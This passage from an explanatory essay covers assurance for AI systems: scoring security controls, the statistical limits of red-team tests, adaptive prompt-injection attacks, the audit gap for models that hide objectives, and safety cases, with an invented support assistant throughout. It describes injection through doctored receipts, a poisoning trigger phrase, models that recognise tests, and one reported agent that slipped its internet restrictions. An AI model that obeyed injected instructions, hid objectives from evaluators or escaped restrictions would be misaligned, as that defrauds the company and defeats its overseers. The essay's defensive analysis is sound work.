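$$\mu = \min(\text{weakest mandatory control},\ \text{strongest compensating control})$$

and an empty group counts as 3. This deals with a problem that ticks conceal. When a defence needs two controls and one is missing, the other earns no credit.

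The result depends on who sorts the controls into the two groups. Suppose the support company scores 3 for filtering users' messages and 0 for checking uploaded files, because it doesn't check them. If the mapping treats both controls as mandatory for input checking, then $\mu = \min(0, 3) = 0$. If it treats them as alternatives, then $\mu = \min(3, 3) = 3$. If input checking is the only mitigation for prompt injection in the table, the attack is rated most feasible under the first mapping and least feasible under the second, although the company's defences are the same. The doctored receipt shows that the first mapping is right, because a filter on messages doesn't protect against attacks in uploaded files.

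Huang and colleagues used a program to run 302 formal checks on their rules, and all passed. The checks prove some useful properties, for instance that every set of scores produces a rating and that improving a control never makes an attack look easier. But both versions of the support company's mapping would pass, because the checks test whether the rules are consistent, not whether a control stops an attack. The researchers acknowledge this. They treat the sorting of controls as a policy decision and record each version so that others can object.

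The researchers tried the method on five open-source AI projects, using the 15 controls for which public files could provide evidence. They then recalculated the ratings as if each project had perfected up to eight of those controls. The total rating across 54 techniques fell by 7 to 18 per cent. But in all five projects, at least one technique kept the worst possible rating because that rating depended on a control that was not among the eight. A company that reported only the total could therefore show steady progress while leaving the easiest method of attack available.

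Huang and colleagues also measured whether two people would fill in the table the same way, which most mappings leave out. Two assessors separately scored the 15 controls for two of the projects. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. On one project they agreed on only seven of the 15. Their widest disagreement was over vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored as missing and the other as fairly strong. They tended to disagree where a project's documents described a practice but nothing in its files showed that anyone enforced it. When the evidence was still ambiguous after discussion, they kept the lower score.

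### The support assistant's table, graded

The first table for the invented company listed controls that *could* act on each threat, but several entries depended on conditions that had to hold. Suppose the company checks those conditions and gives each pairing of control and threat one of four grades. A control *prevents* a threat if it stops at least some attempts, *detects* it if somebody would notice, and *limits* it if it reduces the damage. Otherwise the grade is *none*. Like the assessors above, the company chooses the lower grade when it is unsure. The table shows the pairings that matter most, including some that sound plausible but are graded *none*.

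| Threat (invented example) | Control | Grade | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff password | Multi-factor login | Prevents | A password alone no longer opens an account, though a live copy of the login page may still defeat it | Settings checked on every account; no attack tried |
| Stolen staff password | Role-based access | Limits | The thief gets only what that employee's role allows | Permissions reviewed |
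| Compromised software library | Dependency scanning | Prevents | It blocks versions with published flaws, but not new tampering | A year of scan records |
| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | Filter on user messages | None | It never reads uploaded files | System diagram; one test file |
| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | Role-based access | None | The assistant's own role lets it pay refunds of any size | Permission settings |
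| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | Logging | None | The log records an ordinary refund, and nobody compares refunds with orders | Interviews with two managers |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Encryption in transit | None | It delivers the planted phrase intact | System diagram |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Role-based access | None | The company collects the fraudsters' messages itself | System diagram |
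| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Logging | None | Nobody looks for patterns among refunds | Interviews with two managers |
| One customer extracting another's data | Role-based access | Prevents | Searches return only the logged-in customer's records, though the model may have memorised others in training | Tried with two test accounts |
| One customer extracting another's data | Filter on user messages | Prevents | It blocks some requests for other people's records | Never counted |
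| Dishonest employee | Role-based access | Limits | Staff can misuse only what their roles allow | Permissions reviewed |
| Dishonest employee | Logging | Detects | A manager reviews unusual access to customer records each week | Review notes; no staged test |

In the first table, prompt injection and poisoning had no preventive controls but had at least something under "detect or limit". Now they have no controls in either category. Logging and role-based access still work as the company intended, but their usefulness depended on conditions that turned out to be false. The company learned this from a system diagram, some settings and two conversations, without staging an attack.

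An empty row is strong evidence because the company can confirm it by checking that none of its ten controls is on the attacker's path. The original risk then remains in full, and somebody has to accept it or act on it. The other four rows are much weaker evidence, because showing that a threat is covered requires showing both that a control is on the attacker's path and that it works often enough. The table lists multi-factor login as something that "prevents" password theft whether it stops 99 attempts in 100 or 50, and the company can find out which only by testing.

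An empty row can also be wrong. The people who filled in the table may not have known about a control, or may have run out of time, as seems to have happened with model poisoning in SAFE-AI. Some of the gaps in Anthropic's 2025 security report may be of the same kind. A blank cell could mean either that no control exists or that nobody recorded one. Writing "none" with a reason removes that ambiguity and lets others check the claim. If the support company writes that the filter never reads uploaded files, an engineer who knows better can correct the statement.

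The same applies to entries that claim protection. "Filter on user messages: prevents" is too vague for a customer to dispute. If the entry instead reads "It blocks some requests for other people's records; never counted," the customer knows to ask how many it blocks.

The company can also use the two empty rows to decide where to spend money. If it adopts the rule suggested earlier, that an employee must approve larger refunds, it can enter "limits" beside both prompt injection and poisoning. The evidence column would at first read "introduced this month; never tested". A new filter for typed messages might cost as much, and it would add an entry to the company's published list of controls but leave both rows empty.

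## How much can security testing prove?

The support company can now start to replace "never tested" in its evidence column. Suppose it has introduced the approval rule for larger refunds and has also bought a filter that reads uploaded files before the assistant does. A statement that the filter "passed testing" could answer any of three questions:

1. Is the filter switched on? The tester uploads a file that contains a crude instruction and checks that the filter reacts.
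2. Does it stop known attacks? The tester replays a published collection of injected documents and counts how many get through.
3. Does it stop an attacker who adapts to it? The tester watches what the filter blocks, changes the attack and tries again until the time or money runs out.

The first test is roughly what an auditor does when performing a control again. The third is closest to what a fraudster would do, who can upload another receipt if the first one fails.

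### Declining and blocking

A model may refuse a request that the software around it would have carried out. SC Media, a security trade publication, warns that companies often test only the model's answer and then believe they have tested the system.

Suppose the testers upload 300 doctored receipts that ask for $500, and the assistant refuses every time. No request reached the payment system, so the testers have learned nothing about the approval rule. To test the rule, they have to bypass the model and send the payment system a $500 request directly, as if the assistant had obeyed the receipt. They can then check that the system holds the request until an employee approves it, and whether ten requests of $50, or two requests sent at the same moment, get past the rule.

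A few well-chosen tests of the payment software can show more than hundreds of injection attempts on the model, because ordinary software usually treats the same request the same way each time. SC Media advises companies to test again whenever the model, its document sources or its tools change, and to record the results for each control. If the support company recorded only "no successful injections", readers wouldn't notice that nobody had tested the approval rule.

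A model that recognises an attack may also still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models whether web pages contained prompt injections, and separately had them carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the detection test.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the testers upload $n$ doctored receipts and none produces a refund. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

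$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a fraudster who uploads 100 receipts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one refund. The testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent.

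The bound holds only for attacks like those the testers tried. If all 300 receipts hid their instruction in white text, the company has learned little about instructions inside a photograph. A fraudster can use a kind of attack the testers left out.

The attempts may not be independent either. The company might have written 12 receipts and reworded each one 25 times, in which case a filter that catches one version probably catches the rest. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are. Even a modest $\rho$ of 0.1 gives a divisor of 3.4, which makes the 300 receipts equivalent to about 88 independent ones and raises the bound from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

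### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell a customer how much more confident to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out by comparing two possibilities. In one, the system is bad and produces harmful output at rate $p$. In the other, it is acceptable and does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet of $n$ prompts is

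$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

To update, the customer multiplies the odds that the system is bad by $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. The table gives the number of clean prompts Kaur calculates for three harm rates.

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is bad | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
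| A bad system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds that the system is bad to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The middle row doesn't involve the acceptable system. It comes from the same formula as the upper bound, solved for $n$ instead of $p$.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet all three standards when the harm rate is 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, passing all 520 prompts gives a ratio of only 0.77, so a customer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the system was bad should still put the chance at about 44 per cent. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms, but that for very rare ones developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

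Kaur adds that if a bad system fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a test of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. A bad system would produce about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three, so even a single failure favours the acceptable system. This comparison could mislead a security team, because a fraudster who finds one receipt that reliably produces a refund can send it every day. Kaur treats a failure that testers can reproduce separately, because it shows that the system can fail, and no number of clean results can rule that out.

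The analysis is most useful for deciding how to spend a testing budget. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test breaks a bad defence, and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks a good one. If $n$ independent tests all fail to break the defence, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign breaks 90 per cent of bad defences and 10 per cent of good ones. If the campaign fails to break a defence, the odds that the defence is bad fall to a ninth of their previous value. A benchmark at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign breaks 85 per cent of good defences instead of 10 per cent, its failure lowers the odds only to two-thirds of their previous value. A test that separates good defences from bad ones is therefore better evidence than a much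 larger test that doesn't.

The support company could estimate $q_1$ by having its red team attack the assistant with the upload filter switched off. If the team can't get a refund even then, its failure with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because the company would need a defence it already knows to be good.

Kaur's campaign figures are invented, and the harm rates are assumptions. The ratios also depend on what counts as acceptable. If the comparison were with a system that never fails, the ratio for the 520 clean prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. The analysis also assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong with red teams. If a tester makes a hundred attempts, each based on the one before, they count as one trial, and a second trial requires another tester to start from scratch.

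### Attackers who adapt

Most published defences against prompt injection have done well in tests with known attacks but badly against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90 per cent of the attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

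The human participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could fail, not how easily, so they allowed a lot of computing power. When they attacked the filters, their program also had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a customer of the support company wouldn't have. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they conclude that no test can prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can show is that their best efforts to break it failed.

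More recent models still have the problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the full budget. A robustness figure should therefore be reported with the attacker's budget, as RAND's security levels are. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adapting the attacks raised the rate of compromise from 60.9 to 88.3 per cent against one defence and from 36.9 to 69.8 per cent against another. The second defence had the lowest rate of compromise under adaptive attack among those tested on that type of agent.

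According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the success rates that developers report for prompt injection within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high.

### Counting the attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing models by attack success rate, as a company might when choosing between them, often has no sound basis. They say the rates must represent quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

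Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which had success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98 per cent. The gap may therefore have come mostly from the number of tries.

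The same caution applies to the results of Chen and colleagues, who tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks, using injections collected mostly from real websites. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. A program then revised and retried the ones that failed, and the rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent. But this compares one try per task with as many as 64.

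GPT-5.5 started at 0.49 per cent, so repetition alone could have produced at most about 27 per cent ($1 - 0.9951^{64}$). The attackers reached 65 per cent, so their revisions probably mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite started at 4 per cent, so repetition alone could have produced as much as 93 per cent, almost exactly what the attackers achieved. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports early experiments in which ten adaptive attempts did no better than ten independent repeats of the first. If repetition defeats a defence, the support company could make attacks much less likely to succeed just by limiting how many receipts one customer may upload.

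The second condition often fails because of the judge, usually another model, that decides whether each attack worked. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, one scores 46 per cent and the other 60.

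A judge that misses successful attacks can also make a system look safer than it is. If the judge recognises only 80 per cent of successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 attempts with no recorded success is 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The support company can avoid most of this error by checking its payment records instead of asking a model whether the attack worked.

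The test requests may be unsuitable too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that only one clearly violated the policy the set was meant to test. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model that answered those nine wasn't necessarily unsafe. None of these objections applies to red teams that only want to find out whether an attack is possible, because one success is enough to show that it is.

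### Two filters

The company might add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Like the two controls in the first section's example, filters that each stop 90 per cent of attacks together let through 1 per cent if they fail independently and 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks. Between these extremes, the share that gets through is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + \rho \times 0.09 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

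where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two filters' misses. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to raise the share from 1 per cent to 3.7.

Testing each filter separately can't reveal this correlation. The company has to send the same attacks through both filters and count how many get past both. In an invented example, the first filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the second stops only 60 of those 100. Together they let through 40 attacks, or 4 per cent, although the second filter on its own stops 90 per cent of all attacks.

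Results from Chen and colleagues suggest how much misses can overlap. They had GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, check three text versions of each web page for injections. It missed about 26 per cent of attacks in the version where it did best, and 12 per cent in all three versions. If its misses had been independent, it would have missed less than 3 per cent in all three. The misses of two filters from different makers would probably overlap less than those of one model checking the same page three times.

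Different models can still share weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven agents, but the attackers eventually succeeded against it on about 314 tasks. On 284 of those, they also succeeded against the other six. An adaptive attacker can also search for weaknesses that both models in a pair share, so testing the pair together against known attacks is likely to make it look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, even when they combined several.

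Each new filter also blocks some honest customers. If two filters each wrongly stop 5 per cent of genuine receipts, and their errors are independent, together they stop nearly 10 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the general models that Chen and colleagues used as detectors, but it flagged 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. The researchers' own small detectors flagged 1 to 7 per cent, but they were trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so they might do worse elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent.

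A second layer helps more when it relies on different information. An employee who approves refunds by looking at the receipt may be fooled along with the filter, but one who checks the refund against the company's order records relies on information that the fraudster can't change by editing a receipt.

### The audit gap

Even a skilled tester with a large budget can't learn much about a behaviour that a model shows only outside tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

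Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI rules increasingly ask for evidence about such hidden properties, including the absence of secret objectives. Their inventory has 21 entries: 17 laws, guidelines and similar instruments from at least 13 jurisdictions, and four others for comparison. For each entry, they compare the access to a model that the accepted evidence seems to require with the access outside evaluators usually get. Access ranges from watching the model's behaviour, through reading its documentation, to examining its internals. They call any shortfall in evaluators' access the "audit gap".

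The paper discusses seven instruments in detail and finds the gap in at least some of each one's claims. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest to avoiding it, because many of its claims concern things that a test can measure. California's SB-53, a law on the most capable models, does worst. According to the paper, testing its claims about catastrophic risk would require more access than independent evaluators currently have.

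Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective produces the same test record as a model with no such objective. In Kaur's terms, $q_1$ equals $q_0$, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many tests the evaluators run. This is convincing for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that hides it imperfectly might reveal it in some tests, in which case running many tests would help.

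The inventory is weaker than the argument, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and acknowledge that part of the scoring is a judgement about what access evaluators ought to have. They also list behavioural tests as sufficient for limits on "robustness", which is hard to reconcile with the results on adaptive attackers unless the limit covers only a named set of attacks.

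Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as the output of probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But the researchers in that study had access that outside evaluators rarely get, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods can't yet close the gap on their own.

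The support company has a small version of this problem. A model that has learned to pay out in response to the fraudsters' odd phrase may behave normally in every test that lacks the phrase, so 300,000 attempts without a failure could still miss the poisoning. The company also rents its model, so it probably can't examine the internals. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence about a model from controls that limit the harm whatever the model is like. The approval rule is one of those controls, and the company can test it without knowing the phrase by sending a $500 request straight to the payment system.

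## How can the evidence be set out as an argument that others can check?

The support company now has a list of threats, a graded table of controls and some test results. A customer who wants to know whether a fraudster can still trick the assistant into paying a refund would have to work out how these documents fit together. An assurance case spells this out in a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Sujan et al. (2016) note that operators of petrochemical plants have to submit one to their regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

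### The parts of a case

A case starts with a claim, which has to state its scope. "The assistant is secure" is not a useful claim because no definite finding would prove it false. A useful claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the author chooses a strategy for dividing it into smaller claims. The author keeps dividing until a test, a record or an inspection can support each one. The author also writes down any assumptions, which the argument needs but doesn't prove.

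The last part is the defeaters, the reasons why the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound.

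Engineers usually draw a case as a diagram, commonly in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation, the claims are "goals", boxes labelled "strategy" explain how the author divided them, and "solutions" at the bottom point to the evidence. Notes at the side record the context and assumptions. The claims-arguments-evidence form has fewer kinds of box, and its "argument" explains why the items below support the claim above. The choice of notation matters little, because either can present a good or bad argument.

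### A case for the doctored receipt

Suppose the invented company has refined its approval rule. The assistant can request refunds of up to $500. An employee must approve any refund above $50, and checks it against the company's order records, not the receipt. The payment system pays smaller refunds automatically until they total $2,000 in a month, after which an employee must approve those too. Management has decided it can accept losing $3,000 a month to this threat.

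**Claim.** People who upload documents containing hidden instructions can't obtain more than $3,000 a month, on average, in refunds that the company doesn't owe.

The claim covers the system as deployed on a given date, with any type of file and any number of customer accounts. It does not cover attackers who have help from an employee, or other harms, such as the assistant emailing someone's records to a stranger.

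**Strategy.** Divide refunds by the route they take. The company either pays them automatically or pays them after approval.

1. *Automatic refunds lose at most $2,000 a month.* Testers sent requests straight to the payment system, as if the model had already obeyed a receipt, and could not exceed the monthly cap.
2. *Approved refunds lose at most $1,000 a month on average.* Testers slipped 60 false requests in among the real ones, and employees approved none. By the formula for clean results, employees might still approve up to 5 per cent. The company assumes that fraudsters make no more than 40 such requests a month, which gives $40 \times 0.05 \times \$500 = \$1{,}000$.
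3. *The assistant has no other way to pay anyone.* The permission settings show this, and testers who tried to make a payment by other means failed.

This argument doesn't use the model's resistance to injection or the new upload filter. The filter may well reduce the number of attempts, but the claim would hold without it. A list of controls would give the filter and the monthly cap one line each, so a customer couldn't tell that the company depends on the cap and not the filter.

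The assumption about 40 requests can be wrong, but the company would notice. If the second claim is right, employees reject at least 95 per cent of false requests, so rejections would rise during a wave of fraud.

The company then looks for reasons why the argument might fail.

| Doubt (invented example) | Type | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two requests sent at the same moment might both go through when only $50 of the cap is left | Rebutting | The first test showed that they did. Engineers fixed the payment system, and 1,000 further pairs stayed within the cap |
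| Employees knew about the test and took extra care | Undermining | Testers repeated it without warning, using 60 new false requests, and employees again approved none |
| Hidden instructions could make the assistant alter the order records that employees rely on | Undercutting | The assistant's account can only read the records, and testers' attempts to change them failed |
| The assistant could email an employee to say that a manager has agreed to the refund | Rebutting | The company blocked the assistant from emailing staff |
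| Employees may become careless after months of mostly genuine requests | Undercutting | Remains |

The first and fourth doubts were justified, and the company resolved them by changing the system. If it had written the case only to describe the existing system, both weaknesses would have remained.

The last doubt remains because a test in one month can't show how carefully people will work a year later. If employees approved 15 per cent of false requests, the expected loss on that route would rise to $3,000 a month, and the total to $5,000. The company can repeat the unannounced test every quarter, but it has to accept some doubt between tests and name someone responsible for it.

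### The claim above the claim

Even if the company wrote a case like this for each of its six threats and all six held, it couldn't conclude that its controls cover the threats to the assistant. That conclusion also needs the premise that no other threat in scope could do unacceptable harm. A Common Criteria rationale has the same gap, since it only has to address the threats that the vendor listed.

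The premise is false as it stands, because the company found a seventh threat in its STRIDE analysis, a customer who runs up the bill for the rented model. The company can add this threat to its list and search for more, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

The company should therefore state the premise as a separate claim near the top of the case, where customers will see it, with the evidence for it and the doubt that remains. A customer who thinks the search was too short can then object to that claim without disputing the other six cases.

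### Removing doubts one at a time

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask for arguments that are mostly deductive, so that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The refund case therefore needs its third claim. Without it, a reader could accept that both known routes are safe and still reject the conclusion, because there might be another route. Making the argument deductive doesn't remove that doubt, but the author has to state it.

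Bloomfield and Rushby also set a standard for when a case is finished. They call it indefeasibility, which roughly means that the authors have searched for objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. A finished case records the objections they considered, called defeaters, and the answers to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) turns this into a procedure. The team must either refute each defeater with evidence or accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its main claim has no support. The paper also proposes a way to prioritize defeaters and recommends a process for handling threats discovered after deployment.

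According to *Understanding* (2026), Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation theory to interpret evidence instead of just listing it. In simple terms, evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would be surprised to see that evidence if the claim were false. The company would probably have a signed approval policy whether or not employees followed it, so the policy is weak evidence. Employees rejecting 60 false requests in a row would be stronger evidence, because if they approved one false request in ten, the chance of that result would be $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2 per cent.

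The same paper discusses "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but help people understand. The refund case contains one, because it treats every false request as equally hard to spot. An author can defend such a simplification with a supporting claim, for instance that the testers' requests were at least as convincing as a typical fraudster's. The paper finds that Assurance 2.0 should represent these simplifications more openly and needs ways to show that people have understood an argument.

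Small doubts also add up. Seven threats with three supporting claims each would give 21 claims. If the company were 95 per cent sure of each, and the claims were independent, the chance that all 21 are true would be $0.95^{21}$, or about 34 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust a long case in which every step is merely probable, but a poor basis for a published score, because nobody has measured the 95 per cent. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any technique for calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible result rather than a controlled experiment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence can't be reduced to a single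 measurement.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began proposing safety cases for the most capable AI models in 2024. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside measures would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or, for much more advanced systems, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first kind is the simplest, but developers could no longer use it for biological weapons once they began to say that their models might have dangerous capabilities, so they had to argue that their safeguards work.

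*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal left out companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the support company, so even an excellent safety case from the model's developer probably wouldn't mention refunds.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reworks these proposals to make them more rigorous, using methods from industries that have written safety cases for decades. Its worked example covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal other aims. Anthropic's 2026 policy also moved from lists of controls towards arguments.

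OpenAI took up the idea after a series of incidents. In September 2026, it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.) It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

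卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written in Chinese, is the fullest press account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Under the guidelines, after a training team writes its case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

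The dissent report amounts to a compulsory search for defeaters, and the pause deals with those found late. Both improve on a list of safeguards. But the dissenter works for the same company, and senior managers, who also have an interest in finishing the run, hold the veto. The guidelines are also narrow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside OpenAI or by its customers.

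In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be far better than current practice but doubted that they amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Beside the heading on the completeness of residual risks, thezvi expressed a continuing worry about "the enumeration pattern", which is presumably the same problem of an incomplete threat list.

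By November 18, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. A good safety case would have to show that no single attack defeats them all.

### Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

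A safety case can be long, expensive and worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage in London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

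Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as a paperwork exercise. The support company could make the same mistake if it began its refund case by noting that nobody had ever reported a doctored receipt.

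Critics have used the Nimrod accident to argue against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as its example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the Nimrod safety case created a false sense of security and drew resources away from managing safety.

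Haddon-Cave, however, concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks, and that the crew would not have died. He objected to people assuming safety when they should have been managing risk, and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was among the four it rejected, according to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation authority set up after the review. The Nimrod's safety case therefore shows that neither a structured argument nor an independent adviser guarantees that the analysis gets done. It gives no reason to think that the same people would have found the fire risk with a checklist.

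### Confirmation bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson has made the best-known criticism, that even honest and careful authors who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

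Defenders of safety cases disagree about how serious confirmation bias is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it a credible risk, though they dismiss some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. A contributor to a specialist mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias and pointed out that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to regulators that require safety cases and to regulators that don't. This suggests that any bias doesn't come from the format, but the arguments could still be equally one-sided in both settings.

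Assurance 2.0 offers a more practical reply, which is to have someone argue the other side. The support company could ask two engineers, at least one from outside the team, to write a counter-case arguing that a stranger can get $10,000 a month out of the assistant, and reward them if it is convincing. They would then have good reason to consider the email to an employee, which whoever wrote the original case might prefer not to think about.

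### Do assurance cases improve outcomes?

There is very little evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. cite studies that found a lack of evidence for them as a tool of regulation. Habli and colleagues reply that most other safety activities haven't been shown to work either. That is a fair answer to a critic who prefers another untested method, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a safety case is worth several months' work. Cyber Essentials at least has some insurance figures in its favour, though they are inconclusive.

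Researchers could test assurance cases directly by planting 30 flaws in several copies of a practice system. Half the teams would write an assurance case, the other half would spend the same time on an ordinary security review, and the researchers would count how many flaws each group found and fixed. Until such a test is done, the main argument for assurance cases is that they make a claim easier to challenge. For example, a customer who reads the refund case can dispute the 40 requests, the 60 tests or the $500 limit.

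### Who should see the case

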